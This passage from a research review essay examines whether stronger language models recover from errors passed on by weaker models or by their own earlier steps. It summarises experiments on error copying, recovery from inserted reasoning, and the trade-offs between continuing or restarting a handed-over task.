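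Some scoring rules cannot detect recovery. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chains of tool calls in which each output fed the next call. Evaluators usually score every call against one fixed correct sequence. But after one wrong call, the model lacks the value it needs for the next correct call, and it can't work that value out because hidden constants determine the outputs. The rule in effect puts every later step in case A.

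Under that rule, none of the 580 steps that followed an error returned to the correct sequence. A model that corrected itself a fifth of the time would have scored zero, the same as one that never did. Noorain and colleagues then rescored the saved outputs by checking whether each call followed correctly from the value the model had, even if that value was wrong. With this scoring, an earlier error reduced the rate of correct calls by 15% for one small model and 32% for another, instead of by 100%.

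The larger models made too few mistakes to support a conclusion about scale. One 27-billion-parameter Qwen model made none in 298 steps, so its results don't show how it would treat a wrong value it inherited. A test of strong receivers therefore has to supply the errors, either by planting them or by using a sender that makes them.

Small samples can also produce a misleading ranking. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) ranked five models by how often they copied errors early on from a store of their own notes. With three runs per model, the ranking seemed to predict how often errors later took over the store, with correlations of 0.92 or more. With 44 runs, the correlations fell to between 0.31 and 0.80, and none was significant. By one version of the early-copying measure, the gap between the highest and lowest models shrank from 33 points to 6.

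The wording of instructions can also affect how models rank. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin et al., 2026) tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions and gave them wrong tool results. The four models trained to follow instructions kept their own correct answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. But no ranking of the models held across three wordings of the same instructions.

### Size, training, price and reasoning

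Researchers use "stronger" to mean several things, most often larger. In some narrow tests, larger models copy wrong values much less often. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions to school mathematics problems in which the steps were correct but the final answer was wrong. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time, compared with 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the models were also given the correct steps, so, like the Qwen3 models with two notes, they had information that conflicted with the wrong value.

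*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that larger models were also less likely to repeat a tool call that had just failed, although they were no better at reading the error message. That trend is based on only six models, and the projected size at which the repetition would vanish ranged from 20 billion to 79 billion parameters depending on which model was left out. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), larger models were better at keeping right answers when a user stated a wrong opinion, but they mostly abandoned wrong answers only when the user pointed them to the right one.

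Larger models can also be less likely to copy wrong values even when they are no better at the task. *The Delegation Danger Band* varied the difficulty of a counting task until models of different sizes had the same unaided accuracy. When that accuracy was about 70%, the 1.7-billion-parameter model followed the outdated note 42% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 3% of the time. Training matters as well. On word problems, Llama-3.3-70B adopted the answer it was shown in 25,322 of 77,242 trials, and the older Llama-3.1-70B, which is the same size, did so 34,564 times.

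Price tier is a still rougher guide. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 differ in generation as well as price, so even a clear gap in how often they copy wrong values would not show what a buyer gets from the higher tier.

Reasoning mode can change behavior even within the same model. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a user pressed models to accept wrong answers to difficult puzzles. The models gave in on 3.5% of the puzzles they could reliably solve and on 35.5% of those they couldn't. At the maximum reasoning setting, two models never adopted a wrong answer in about 1,200 conversations.

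This suggests one way in which capability could lower the copy rate with no change in how trusting a model is. If s is the share of wrong values that arrive with problems the receiver can solve alone, then

copy rate = s × (rate on solvable problems) + (1 − s) × (rate on the rest)

At the rates above, a receiver that can solve 30% of the problems copies about 26% of the wrong values, and one that can solve 90% copies about 7%. The better receiver copies less only because there are fewer problems for which it has no answer of its own.

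That works only if a model uses its own ability when handed an answer, and often it doesn't. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer most questions from the transactions but still followed the lone outdated note. Reasoning before answering did not remove the harm from outdated notes either. A model may be more likely to work the puzzle out for itself when a user argues for an answer than when a report gives it a finished number.

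A direct test would take wrong values produced by a real weaker model and give the same ones to many receiving models that also have the evidence. It would measure each receiver's unaided accuracy separately and run each receiver with and without extended reasoning. It would need about 29 models, roughly three times as many as Kawada and Kellis used for arithmetic, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.5 between capability and copy rate.

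## Whether stronger models recover from wrong reasoning they are given

When the receiver gets the wrong total of 3,875 as a finished number, it reads the number and then begins its own work. Some systems instead pass on unfinished reasoning. For example, the sender might write "1,240 + 385 + 2,160 = 3,875, and now the tax at 8%", and the receiver has to write the next sentence.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, given all the text so far. Markers in that text separate the user's words and tool results from the model's own. If the software places the sender's reasoning after the marker that opens the receiver's turn, nothing distinguishes the sender's steps from the receiver's. The receiver can then recover only by breaking off what looks like its own argument, because it has no separate message to accept or reject.

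### Returning to the question after a distraction

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested whether models can recover from wrong reasoning they are given. They used 15 open-weight reasoning models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters), which write out a long line of thought before answering. The main mathematics test had 200 questions that every model had answered correctly in all eight tries. Li and Goyal cut off a model's reasoning at the end of a sentence, added "Wait. Let me think", and pasted in the first fifth of the same model's reasoning about a different question. The model then continued, with the original question still in its prompt. Li and Goyal counted it as having recovered if it answered the original question correctly.

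They inserted the text at five points, from the start of the reasoning to 80% of the way through. In a variant, they also kept the opening paragraph of the model's own reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks | Recovered (average of five points) | Recovered (text inserted at the very start) | Recovered with own opening kept (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5% | 60.6% | 44.0% | 89.5% |
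| R1-Llama-8B | 54.1% | 81.4% | 65.5% | 93.5% |
| DeepMath-1.5B | 54.8% | 88.0% | 71.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 55.3% | 82.4% | 61.5% | 95.2% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2% | 95.2% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.6% | 73.5% | 48.5% | 90.5% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% | 56.8% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72.1% | 85.6% | 81.5% | 93.0% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% | 84.7% |
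| Qwen3-8B | 79.1% | 85.9% | 71.0% | 93.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% | 53.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% | 32.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.1% | 87.8% | 68.0% | 84.5% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% | 57.1% |

Across all 15 models, there is no clear trend between benchmark accuracy and recovery. The rank correlation is −0.21, with a rough 95% interval from −0.7 to 0.4. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 at mathematics, recovered 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a twentieth of the parameters, recovered 98.4%. On coding problems, where the average recovery rate was lower (59% against 75%), the correlation across 14 models is −0.40, which could also be due to chance.

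Models recovered least often when the inserted text came first. They did so 56% of the time on average, compared with 77% to 81% at the later points. Delegated pipelines usually resemble this hardest case, because the receiver has written nothing of its own when it takes over from the sender.

Models tend to begin by restating the question. Li and Goyal suspected that this keeps the rest of the reasoning on topic, so they kept the opening paragraph in the variant. R1-Qwen-32B's recovery from text inserted at the start rose from 21% to 74.5%, and the average over all five insertion points rose for 12 of the 15 models.

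When the opening was kept, all six models with 30 billion or more parameters recovered less often than any of the nine smaller ones, and the correlation between recovery rate and benchmark accuracy was −0.67. This pattern would be unlikely to arise by chance among 15 independent models, but several of these models descend from one another, and the pattern was found after the fact.

The main limit of the test is that the inserted text was about a different question, so a model could recover by noticing the change of subject without checking any steps. A weaker model's mistake is usually in an argument about the right question, as the 3,875 is. Such a mistake is harder to notice, but it also leaves the receiving model more correct work to build on, so recovery rates for real mistakes could be higher or lower than these. The inserted text also came from the same model, but this matters much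 less. With text from five other models, AM-Thinking recovered 33.9% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 97.5%.

### Mistakes that lead to new mistakes

Earlier errors can also make later steps less reliable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total. The prompt listed common words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At every turn the model got one word and replied with the new total. All but two 4-billion-parameter models did the first step almost perfectly. But even the best of the seven, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

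Some of this happens because the chance of a mistake accumulates over steps. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. That probability falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or about 69 steps when p is 0.99. But Sinha and colleagues found that p itself fell as the task went on.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with prepared ones and varied how many were wrong. Among histories of the same length, those with more wrong totals led to lower accuracy at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a history full of mistakes.

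Larger models handled long histories better, but greater size did not help when those histories contained errors. When every earlier reply was correct, accuracy at turn 100 improved with size, and three models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Those three still became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose.

Thinking mode did remove the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier reply was wrong as when every one was right. One possible reason is that their training rewarded correct answers instead of likely text. Another is that the software deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each turn. Gemma models that reasoned step by step without this training still made more mistakes after a flawed history. But their history included the flawed reasoning as well as the wrong totals,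 so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

The experiment measures new errors, not repair. A reply counts as right if the model correctly adds the new value to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. A receiver that inherits 3,875 instead of 3,785, adds an invoice for 500 and reports 4,375 would be scored as right. Taken literally, the rule would even score a receiver as wrong if it found the swapped digits and reported the true total of 4,285. So thinking mode keeps old mistakes from causing new ones, but the receiver may still pass the old mistakes on.

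Sinha and colleagues also tried two remedies. In the first, they told the models to verify the previous total at each turn and recompute it if necessary. The Gemma models initially did better, but the checks filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

The second remedy was to keep only the most recent turns in the context. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model became more accurate as fewer turns were kept. This works here because each step needs only the last total and the word list. However, it would not correct a wrong last total, and it removes the earlier words a receiver would need to recompute that total, so it can turn case B into case A.

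### Seeing earlier wrong attempts

A shorter history of wrong answers can also mislead a model. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 43 problems about the positions and intersections of shapes. In one version, the conversation already contained two replies with the same wrong answer, presented as the model's own. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The wrong answer was usually the model's most common mistake and came without reasoning.

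| Model | Accuracy with no wrong answer shown | After two wrong replies | After a user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |

Stronger models lost less accuracy after being given wrong replies. After two wrong replies, GPT-4.1 lost 64% of its original accuracy, Gemini 41% and Sonnet 6%. Three small open models showed the same pattern on six sets of multiple-choice questions. After five wrong replies, average accuracy dropped from 41% to 16% for Gemma-2-2B, from 58% to 38% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 65% to 49% for Qwen3-4B. Three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six, so neither group is strong evidence alone, but both show the same trend.

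Nam and colleagues nevertheless conclude that initial competence is not strongly correlated with susceptibility. They used a different calculation, comparing problems within a single model to test whether a model that sees wrong answers still does best on the problems it found easiest without them. After two wrong replies, the correlation between accuracy on a problem with and without errors in view was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Sonnet and 0.73 for Gemini. For seven small open models on graduate-level science questions, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.47.

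Each of these correlations describes one model, so they don't show whether stronger models resist errors better. The correlations for Sonnet and Gemini aren't especially low. GPT-4.1 is the worrying case, because it was hardly more likely to keep a right answer on a problem it had found easy than on one it had found hard. The earlier suggestion was that better models copy less because they can solve more problems alone. That assumes a model is less likely to copy an error on a problem it can solve, which apparently wasn't true of GPT-4.1. The correlation can weaken further as a model is given more wrong replies. For Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 0.30 after two wrong replies to about zero after ten.

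When the small models answered wrongly, they often repeated the planted mistake. After two wrong replies, between 45% and 87% of their wrong answers matched it, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options.

### A slip in a worked solution

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ran the experiment closest to the invoice example. They gave 13 models the first few steps of a solution to a school mathematics problem and asked them to finish it. Some openings were correct, and others contained a single wrong equation. One opening gave 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Another gave 40 − 7 as 89, but Gemini 3 Flash called the figure a typo, used 33 and got the problem right.

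Aravindan and Kejriwal also tested four changes other than a wrong equation: switching units partway, adding a false claim attributed to the problem's author, removing steps, and padding the solution with irrelevant remarks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost compared with a correct opening, with gains shown as negative numbers.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Arithmetic error | Switched unit | False claim | Missing steps |
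|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 | 58 | 33 | 7 | 15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 56 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 35 | 7 | 17 | 3 |
| Ministral 8B | 8 | 29 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 5 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 675 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 685 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not public | 25 | 20 | −2 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not public | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
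| Gemini 3 Flash | not public | −1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not public | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | not public | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Damage from arithmetic errors falls steeply with model size. Among the eight models with published sizes, a tenfold increase in parameters goes with a loss about 21 points smaller. Aravindan and Kejriwal put the figure at 17 points for all 13 models, but they had to guess the sizes of the closed ones. The loss falls from more than 55 points at 3 to 4 billion parameters to about 30 at 8 billion and 5 at 109 billion. Losses are small among the four largest models with published sizes and show no further trend, so a straight line describes the relationship poorly.

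The trends are much shallower for the other changes. A tenfold increase in model size recovers 3 to 4 points for switched units, false claims and missing steps, and almost none for irrelevant remarks. This is mostly because these changes did little damage to begin with, which left little for larger models to recover.

Switched units are a doubtful test of error correction, because writing 160 minutes as 9,600 seconds is not a mistake and some of the questions didn't specify a unit for the answer. The paper's abstract says that even the largest models lose 20–30% on this test, but its results show them losing 1 to 8 points.

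These results look far more encouraging for strong models than Li and Goyal's, but the two experiments don't contradict each other. One difference is the size of the models tested. Li and Goyal's largest models had 32 billion parameters. Among models whose sizes are published, the smallest that lost only a few points when given a wrong sum was Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

The two papers also presented the supplied reasoning differently. In *Fragile Thoughts*, the opening was identifiable to the models as supplied material, and several replies mention "the partial solution" before working through the problem from the beginning. Li and Goyal put the foreign text inside the model's own thinking, where it is harder for the model to assess as outside material.

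Finally, many of the planted results were absurd. One opening gave 9 × 4 as 15, which a rough estimate is enough to reject. A rough estimate would not catch a more plausible error such as 3,875, so the large models' small losses would probably have been larger if the planted errors had been less obvious.

### What a receiver takes from someone else's reasoning

A system could protect the receiver by removing final answers from the reasoning it passes on, if a wrong step did harm only once it had produced a wrong final answer. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Reasoning that Travels*. They gave four weaker models the reasoning of three stronger ones, in ten portions of increasing length. This reverses the usual pipeline, but it separates copying an answer from continuing an argument. The receiver had to answer immediately in one condition and could reason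 further first in the other.

On AIME competition problems, the weaker models scored between 16% and 46% alone, and the stronger models between 70% and 84%. With the complete reasoning, the average gap between them shrank to less than 0.2 percentage points.

In 94.5% of cases where both models got the AIME problem right, receivers that had to answer immediately first succeeded only after the text had stated the answer. Receivers that could continue reasoning first succeeded before that point in 88% of cases, so they were using the argument and not just copying the answer.

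A wrong step could presumably mislead such a receiver just as early, in which case deleting the sender's final answer would leave much of the problem in place. This is an inference, because the reasoning in these experiments was mostly right.

Li and Goyal found that correct reasoning helped much less on problems the receiver could almost never solve alone. No model solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems in the set common to all the models when given part of a stronger model's reasoning. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding, because their gap closed only with complete reasoning, which usually contains the answer, and their problems weren't chosen to be too hard for the receiver.

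When given correct partial reasoning on problems they could always solve alone, all 15 models still got at least 98% right. AM-Thinking may have done so simply by following the text it was given, since it followed distractions too. But Qwen3-1.7B got 98.9% right with correct reasoning and recovered from distractions 98.4% of the time. This suggests that a model can avoid copying errors without spoiling correct work, at least when the bad text is plainly off topic.

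### How training affects recovery

Models with similar benchmark scores recovered at very different rates, so Li and Goyal looked for the cause in training. They used distillation, a common method that trains a small model on solutions written by a larger one, its teacher. They trained two small Qwen models, of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on correct solutions from AM-Thinking, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The students were about equally good at mathematics, but those taught by AM-Thinking recovered from distractions significantly less often. Because the training solutions were all correct, these students must have picked up the weakness from the way AM-Thinking reasons.

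Reinforcement learning then removed the difference. In this method, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It raised the AM-Thinking students' recovery by 15 to 29 points, but their mathematics scores by only 5 to 8. In the main results, R1-Qwen-1.5B recovered 60.6% of the time, while DeepMath-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B, which were both made from it by further reinforcement learning, recovered 88.0% and 82.4% of the time.

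Reinforcement learning does not guarantee recovery, however, because AM-Thinking was also trained with it. The amount of training data may also matter. LIMO-32B, trained on only 817 selected examples, had the lowest recovery rate. When Li and Goyal trained 3-billion-parameter models on similarly small sets, recovery varied widely between saved versions of the same model even when their benchmark scores were similar, so those scores would not reveal the difference.

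Li and Goyal explain the benefit by arguing that a model trained on successful solutions never learns what to do when reasoning goes wrong, while reinforcement learning exposes a model to its own failed attempts and rewards it for recovering from them. They did not test this explanation. If it's right, training that starts the model from a wrong attempt and rewards it for reaching the right answer should work even better.

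Nam and colleagues added wrong answers to the training prompts of three small models. The table shows the models' accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, when the prompts included wrong answers.

| Model and type of error | Before training | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, user's wrong suggestion | 72% | 14% | 92% |
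| Qwen2.5-3B, three wrong replies | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-2B, user's wrong suggestion | 57% | 68% | 87% |
| Gemma-2-2B, three wrong replies | 55% | 71% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B, user's wrong suggestion | 92% | 93% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B, three wrong replies | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning had no consistent effect on whether models recovered from wrong reasoning, and it made one model far more likely to go along with a wrong suggestion. Training with planted errors helped where there was much room for improvement, and some of the benefit carried over to new material. When shown three wrong replies, Gemma answered 34% of graduate-level science questions correctly after training with planted errors, and 4% after ordinary training. Qwen3-4B gained nothing on science, but a separate version trained with planted errors on social reasoning scored about 18 points higher in that area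 than after ordinary training.

The planted errors were wrong answers with no reasoning, so it's uncertain how well this would carry over to a plausible wrong argument. The training also didn't consistently help models retry after their own mistakes. With three attempts at each graduate-level question, Qwen3-4B reached 54% both before and after training with planted errors.

This kind of practice could also teach a model to reject whatever it sees, because that works well if every answer shown in training is wrong. In a pipeline, the model would also discard the sender's correct answers, which raises b, the rate at which the receiver replaces correct values with wrong ones. If training mixed correct and incorrect beginnings, rejecting everything would no longer work well.

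### Which improvements help

Greater basic competence helps a model when the error it receives is a step it can easily check. This is the most likely reason models with over 100 billion parameters lose so little accuracy when given a wrong sum, and it should hold for newer models too. Greater competence helps much less when the model has to abandon a line of reasoning that is already under way. AM-Thinking could solve all 200 questions, but it failed to recover on two thirds of them when given wrong reasoning.

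Training matters more than size for recovering from wrong reasoning. Thinking mode stopped old errors from causing new ones, while a fiftyfold increase in parameters did not, and reinforcement learning improved recovery much more than it improved mathematics. Recent models have usually had more thinking and more reinforcement learning, so there is reason to expect progress. But benchmark scores can also rise without any improvement in recovery, as apparently happened with AM-Thinking, so a higher score is weak evidence that a model will stop following a weaker model's faulty argument.

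The figure of 3,875 falls between the cases these experiments cover. It's on topic, so no change of subject alerts the receiver, and it's close enough to the right answer that a rough estimate wouldn't expose the error. A receiver that redoes the sum will almost certainly find the mistake, but one that carries on from "and now the tax at 8%" has no reason to check the sum, however good its arithmetic is.

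## Whether to continue a weaker model's work or start again

A system doesn't have to hand over unfinished reasoning as it stands. When a task moves to a stronger model partway through, the software has three main options:

- Continue: the stronger model gets the full history of what the weaker model thought and did, plus any files it edited.
- Keep the product: the stronger model gets the edited files but not the history.
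- Restart: the stronger model gets only the original task.

Suppose a weaker model adds three amounts incorrectly and enters the result, 3,875, in a spreadsheet. A stronger model that continues the work receives the faulty addition and the spreadsheet, while one given only the weaker model's output receives the spreadsheet and the three amounts. Only a restart is certain to remove the error, but it also discards whatever the weaker model got right.

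### Taking over a coding task

Ganz and colleagues compared these options on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real software issues with automated tests to check each solution. Opus 4.7 took over from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol took over from GPT-5.6 Luna.

Ganz and colleagues switched models at seven points, between the 5th and 50th percentiles of the number of steps the weaker model takes on tasks of similar difficulty. On medium tasks, for example, Opus took over from Haiku after 35 to 66 steps. The comparison covers only tasks the weaker model was still working on at the switch. Besides the options above, they tried replacing the history with a summary and ran every handover in the opposite direction, for a total of 58,000 runs.

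Their main measure, quality recovery, is the share of the gap between the two models that a handover closes. If R is the percentage of tasks solved, then

quality recovery = 100 × (R − R_weak) / (R_strong − R_weak)

Haiku alone solved 60.7% of the tasks, Opus alone solved 79.2%, and Opus continuing from Haiku's full history solved 69.2%. Switching to Opus therefore closed 8.5 of the 18.5 percentage points between the two models, a quality recovery of 46%. Ganz and colleagues report 47% because they calculate quality recovery separately at each switch point and then average the results.

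| What the stronger model received | Claude: solved | Claude: recovery | Claude: cost per task | GPT: solved | GPT: recovery | GPT: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history and files | 69.2% | 47% | $1.61 | 67.5% | 36% | $0.36 |
| Weaker model's summary and files | 71.8% | 60% | $0.75 | 68.8% | 40% | $0.27 |
| Its own summary and files | 69.6% | 49% | $0.98 | 68.8% | 40% | $0.43 |
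| Files only | 72.4% | 64% | $0.81 | 79.7% | 84% | $0.50 |
| Original task only (restart) | 79.2% | 100% | $0.90 | 83.7% | 100% | $0.51 |

Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart figures by adding the cost of the abandoned work to the stronger model's results when working alone, rather than from separate runs. Recovery is therefore 100% by construction.

For the Claude pair, continuing cost the most and solved the fewest tasks. It cost $1.61 a task, compared with $0.90 for abandoning Haiku's work and restarting. Most of the expense came from Opus re-reading Haiku's long history. Each step after the switch cost 2.2 times as much with the full history as with Haiku's summary.

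For the GPT pair, restarting cost 15 cents more per task than continuing but solved 16 more tasks per hundred, so each additional solution cost about 93 cents.

These switches happened at fixed points, however well the weaker model was doing, and Haiku would have finished most of the tasks correctly by itself. Users normally switch to a stronger model because the weaker one is doing badly, so the inherited work is probably worse in real use, which would strengthen the case for restarting.

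### How much of the loss comes from inherited errors

Ganz and colleagues didn't count the mistakes in the weaker model's work or record what became of them, so their results don't give a copy rate. But their scores do give a rough division of the loss between the files and the history. Opus scored 6.8 points lower when it kept the files than when it restarted, and another 3.2 points lower when it was also given the history. For Sol, the drops were 4.0 and 12.2 points. The files therefore account for about two thirds of the loss for Opus and about a quarter for Sol.

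A stronger model that continues a weaker model's work inherits more than errors. Half-finished edits take effort to understand even if they are correct. The weaker model's history makes the context longer and introduces an unfamiliar way of working, as well as wrong conclusions.

Sol took over from Luna after about 10 steps, on average, and then worked for about 7 more if it had the full history, or about 15 if it had only the files. Alone, it took 17. With the full history, Sol may have stopped early because it accepted Luna's conclusions without checking them. The history could also have saved it some legitimate searching, but that wouldn't explain why it solved so many fewer tasks. Opus took about 27 steps in both conditions, so the early-stopping explanation doesn't extend to the Claude pair.

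Opus might also have mistaken Haiku's reasoning for its own, since the full history didn't show that the model had changed. When Ganz and colleagues added a message saying that a different model had done the earlier work, the share of tasks solved rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%.

The handovers from strong to weak are better evidence that the content of the history matters. When the history was dropped in that direction, quality recovery fell from 50% to 28% for Claude and from 79% to 53% for GPT. Another model's history is evidently not harmful just because it's long or unfamiliar. The comparison isn't clean, because a weak receiver may need guidance that a strong one can do without, but it suggests that the history hurts a strong receiver partly because it contains wrong turns.

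A system can also keep the history without making the receiver read all of it. *AgentBaton* (2026) compared putting the history in the receiver's context with saving it as a log file, and favoured the log file when a cheap model hands over to a capable one. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) found that a structured record of the earlier work helped all six receivers tested to find relevant evidence in a code repository, and helped most of them to continue unfinished work. The models that were best at finding evidence were not the best at continuing the work.

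### Late requirements and web search

Continuing worked much better in two other settings. In the first, a user revealed the requirements of a task one at a time in a conversation. Opus took over from Haiku partway through and recovered 86% of the quality gap. Haiku couldn't have finished these tasks before the switch, because the last requirement arrived only after Opus had taken over.

The second was BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that require searching the web. Sol recovered 96% of the gap when it continued Luna's searches, but continuing cost more than restarting. Luna's 23 steps shortened Sol's work by only 3 steps, from 33.4 to 30.4.

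Recovery was probably high partly because a search leaves behind pages the receiver can read and judge, as in case B, while a coding task also leaves edits that the receiver has to find and undo. Ganz and colleagues didn't test this explanation. In these two settings, they also tested only handoffs that included the full history, so leaving it out might have worked even better.

### Defects that stay in the code

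A model that keeps the files needs to notice what is wrong with them. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build software features in stages, each extending the code from the one before. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents never learned the results. After passing one stage, agents passed the next stage's tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time, compared with 22.6% after failing one.

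Harder projects may explain part of this gap, because an agent that fails one stage of a difficult project is likely to fail the next stage anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore compared agents that had passed the previous stage with agents that had failed it, on the same stage of the same project. The gap shrank only a little, to 72.6% against 29.0%. But the agents that had passed were probably stronger on average, which would explain some of the remaining gap.

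In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Claude Opus 5.5, which completed the most features, missed 95.2%. The ten agents showed no clear relationship between completing features and noticing errors.

The agents' own tests rarely exposed the problem. After a failed stage, agents often finished the next stage with their own tests passing, but the code then passed the hidden tests of new behaviour only 24.5% of the time.

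Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *CHAINSWE*, isolated the effect of inherited code more directly, by giving the same model the same bug with different starting code. Seven models worked through 100 sequences of related bugs:

| What the model started from | Bugs solved |
|---|---|
| Code with the developers' correct fixes for all earlier bugs | 58.9% |
| Code with the model's own earlier fixes | 36.5% |
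| Code with its own earlier fixes, plus its conversation history | 36.9% |

Dropping the history made almost no difference here because the damage was in the code. About half of the failures on later bugs (318 of 663 in the basic setup) were on bugs the same model could solve when it started from correct code. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because Jin and colleagues kept only sequences in which another model had solved most of the bugs from correct code.

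Many of the inherited defects were omissions. In one project, the developers had changed five files to fix a bug, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. A later fix failed because it depended on changes to the other three. Some omissions cannot be recognised from the earlier report, so even a careful receiver could not be expected to find them.

In both experiments, the agents inherited their own code, not a weaker model's. A different model might notice more because it doesn't share the assumptions behind the error. Still, the results show that a model can keep building on a defect it is free to inspect.

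### Cleaning the record but not the error

Software could also edit the history, for example by replacing a mistaken step with the correct one. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using tasks such as filling in a weekly plan, where the agent must look up which meal or venue belongs in each slot. They stopped 319 runs after a model had saved a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue them. They left the wrong value in the plan and varied the history.

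| History given to the new model | Upcoming slots filled correctly |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Rewritten as if the earlier model had saved the correct value | 44% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no information | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a note naming the error and giving the correct value | 66% |

The rewritten history lowered the score even though it contained the correct value, so receivers weren't just copying whatever value they saw. A receiver has no reason to go back to a slot that the history shows as correctly filled, which may explain some of the loss. But most of the loss was in other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues don't know why.

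The helpful note is hard to reproduce in practice because whoever writes it must already know the right answer. In a follow-up, a note that identified the wrong value but gave no replacement had no clear effect. Most runs hit a limit of 24 steps, which may have affected the size of these differences.

This result is compatible with the benefit of dropping the history in coding tasks. In those tasks, Opus or Sol learned from a short message only that a previous agent had changed some files, so it had to check the files to find out their state. A falsified history gives a model a reason not to check, but a truthful list of changes can prompt it to check, as in the takeover tests by Wu and colleagues, where the list revealed test files that an earlier model had edited.

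A second experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped each task just after a model had changed a database, then independently varied whether the change was really there and whether the history contained a success or failure message.

| | Success message | Failure message |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing from the database | 28% | 45% |
| Change present in the database | 49% | 38% |

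The figures are the share of tasks the new model completed, which was higher in both rows when the message was true. In tasks where the original step had added a record, Sonnet added a duplicate in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after the true success message.

Starting again can repeat an action that should happen only once. *Do Not Restart* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but has not yet sent the receipt. A model that starts again may repeat the payment, and one that assumes the job is finished will never send the receipt. A system can restart safely only if it can undo what the weaker model did, as Ganz and colleagues could by returning the code to its original state. Otherwise the receiving model has to continue, and it needs an accurate account of what has already happened.

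### The value of a weak draft

In a draft-and-review pipeline there is usually nothing to undo, so the system can discard the draft whenever it likes. The stronger model might improve on the draft just by solving the problem again, in which case the draft contributed nothing. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, separated the two effects by measuring accuracy in four conditions:

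- x₁: the weaker model answers alone.
- x₂: the stronger model reviews the weaker model's draft.
- x₃: the stronger model answers directly, with no draft.
- x₄: the stronger model gets the same review prompt as in x₂, but with an empty draft that has the right format and no useful content.

The total gain from review then splits into three parts:

x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄)

The first part is the gain from a stronger model solving the problem again. The second comes from the review prompt and the format of the draft, and the third from the draft's actual content. These are the results on 1,054 competitive programming problems:

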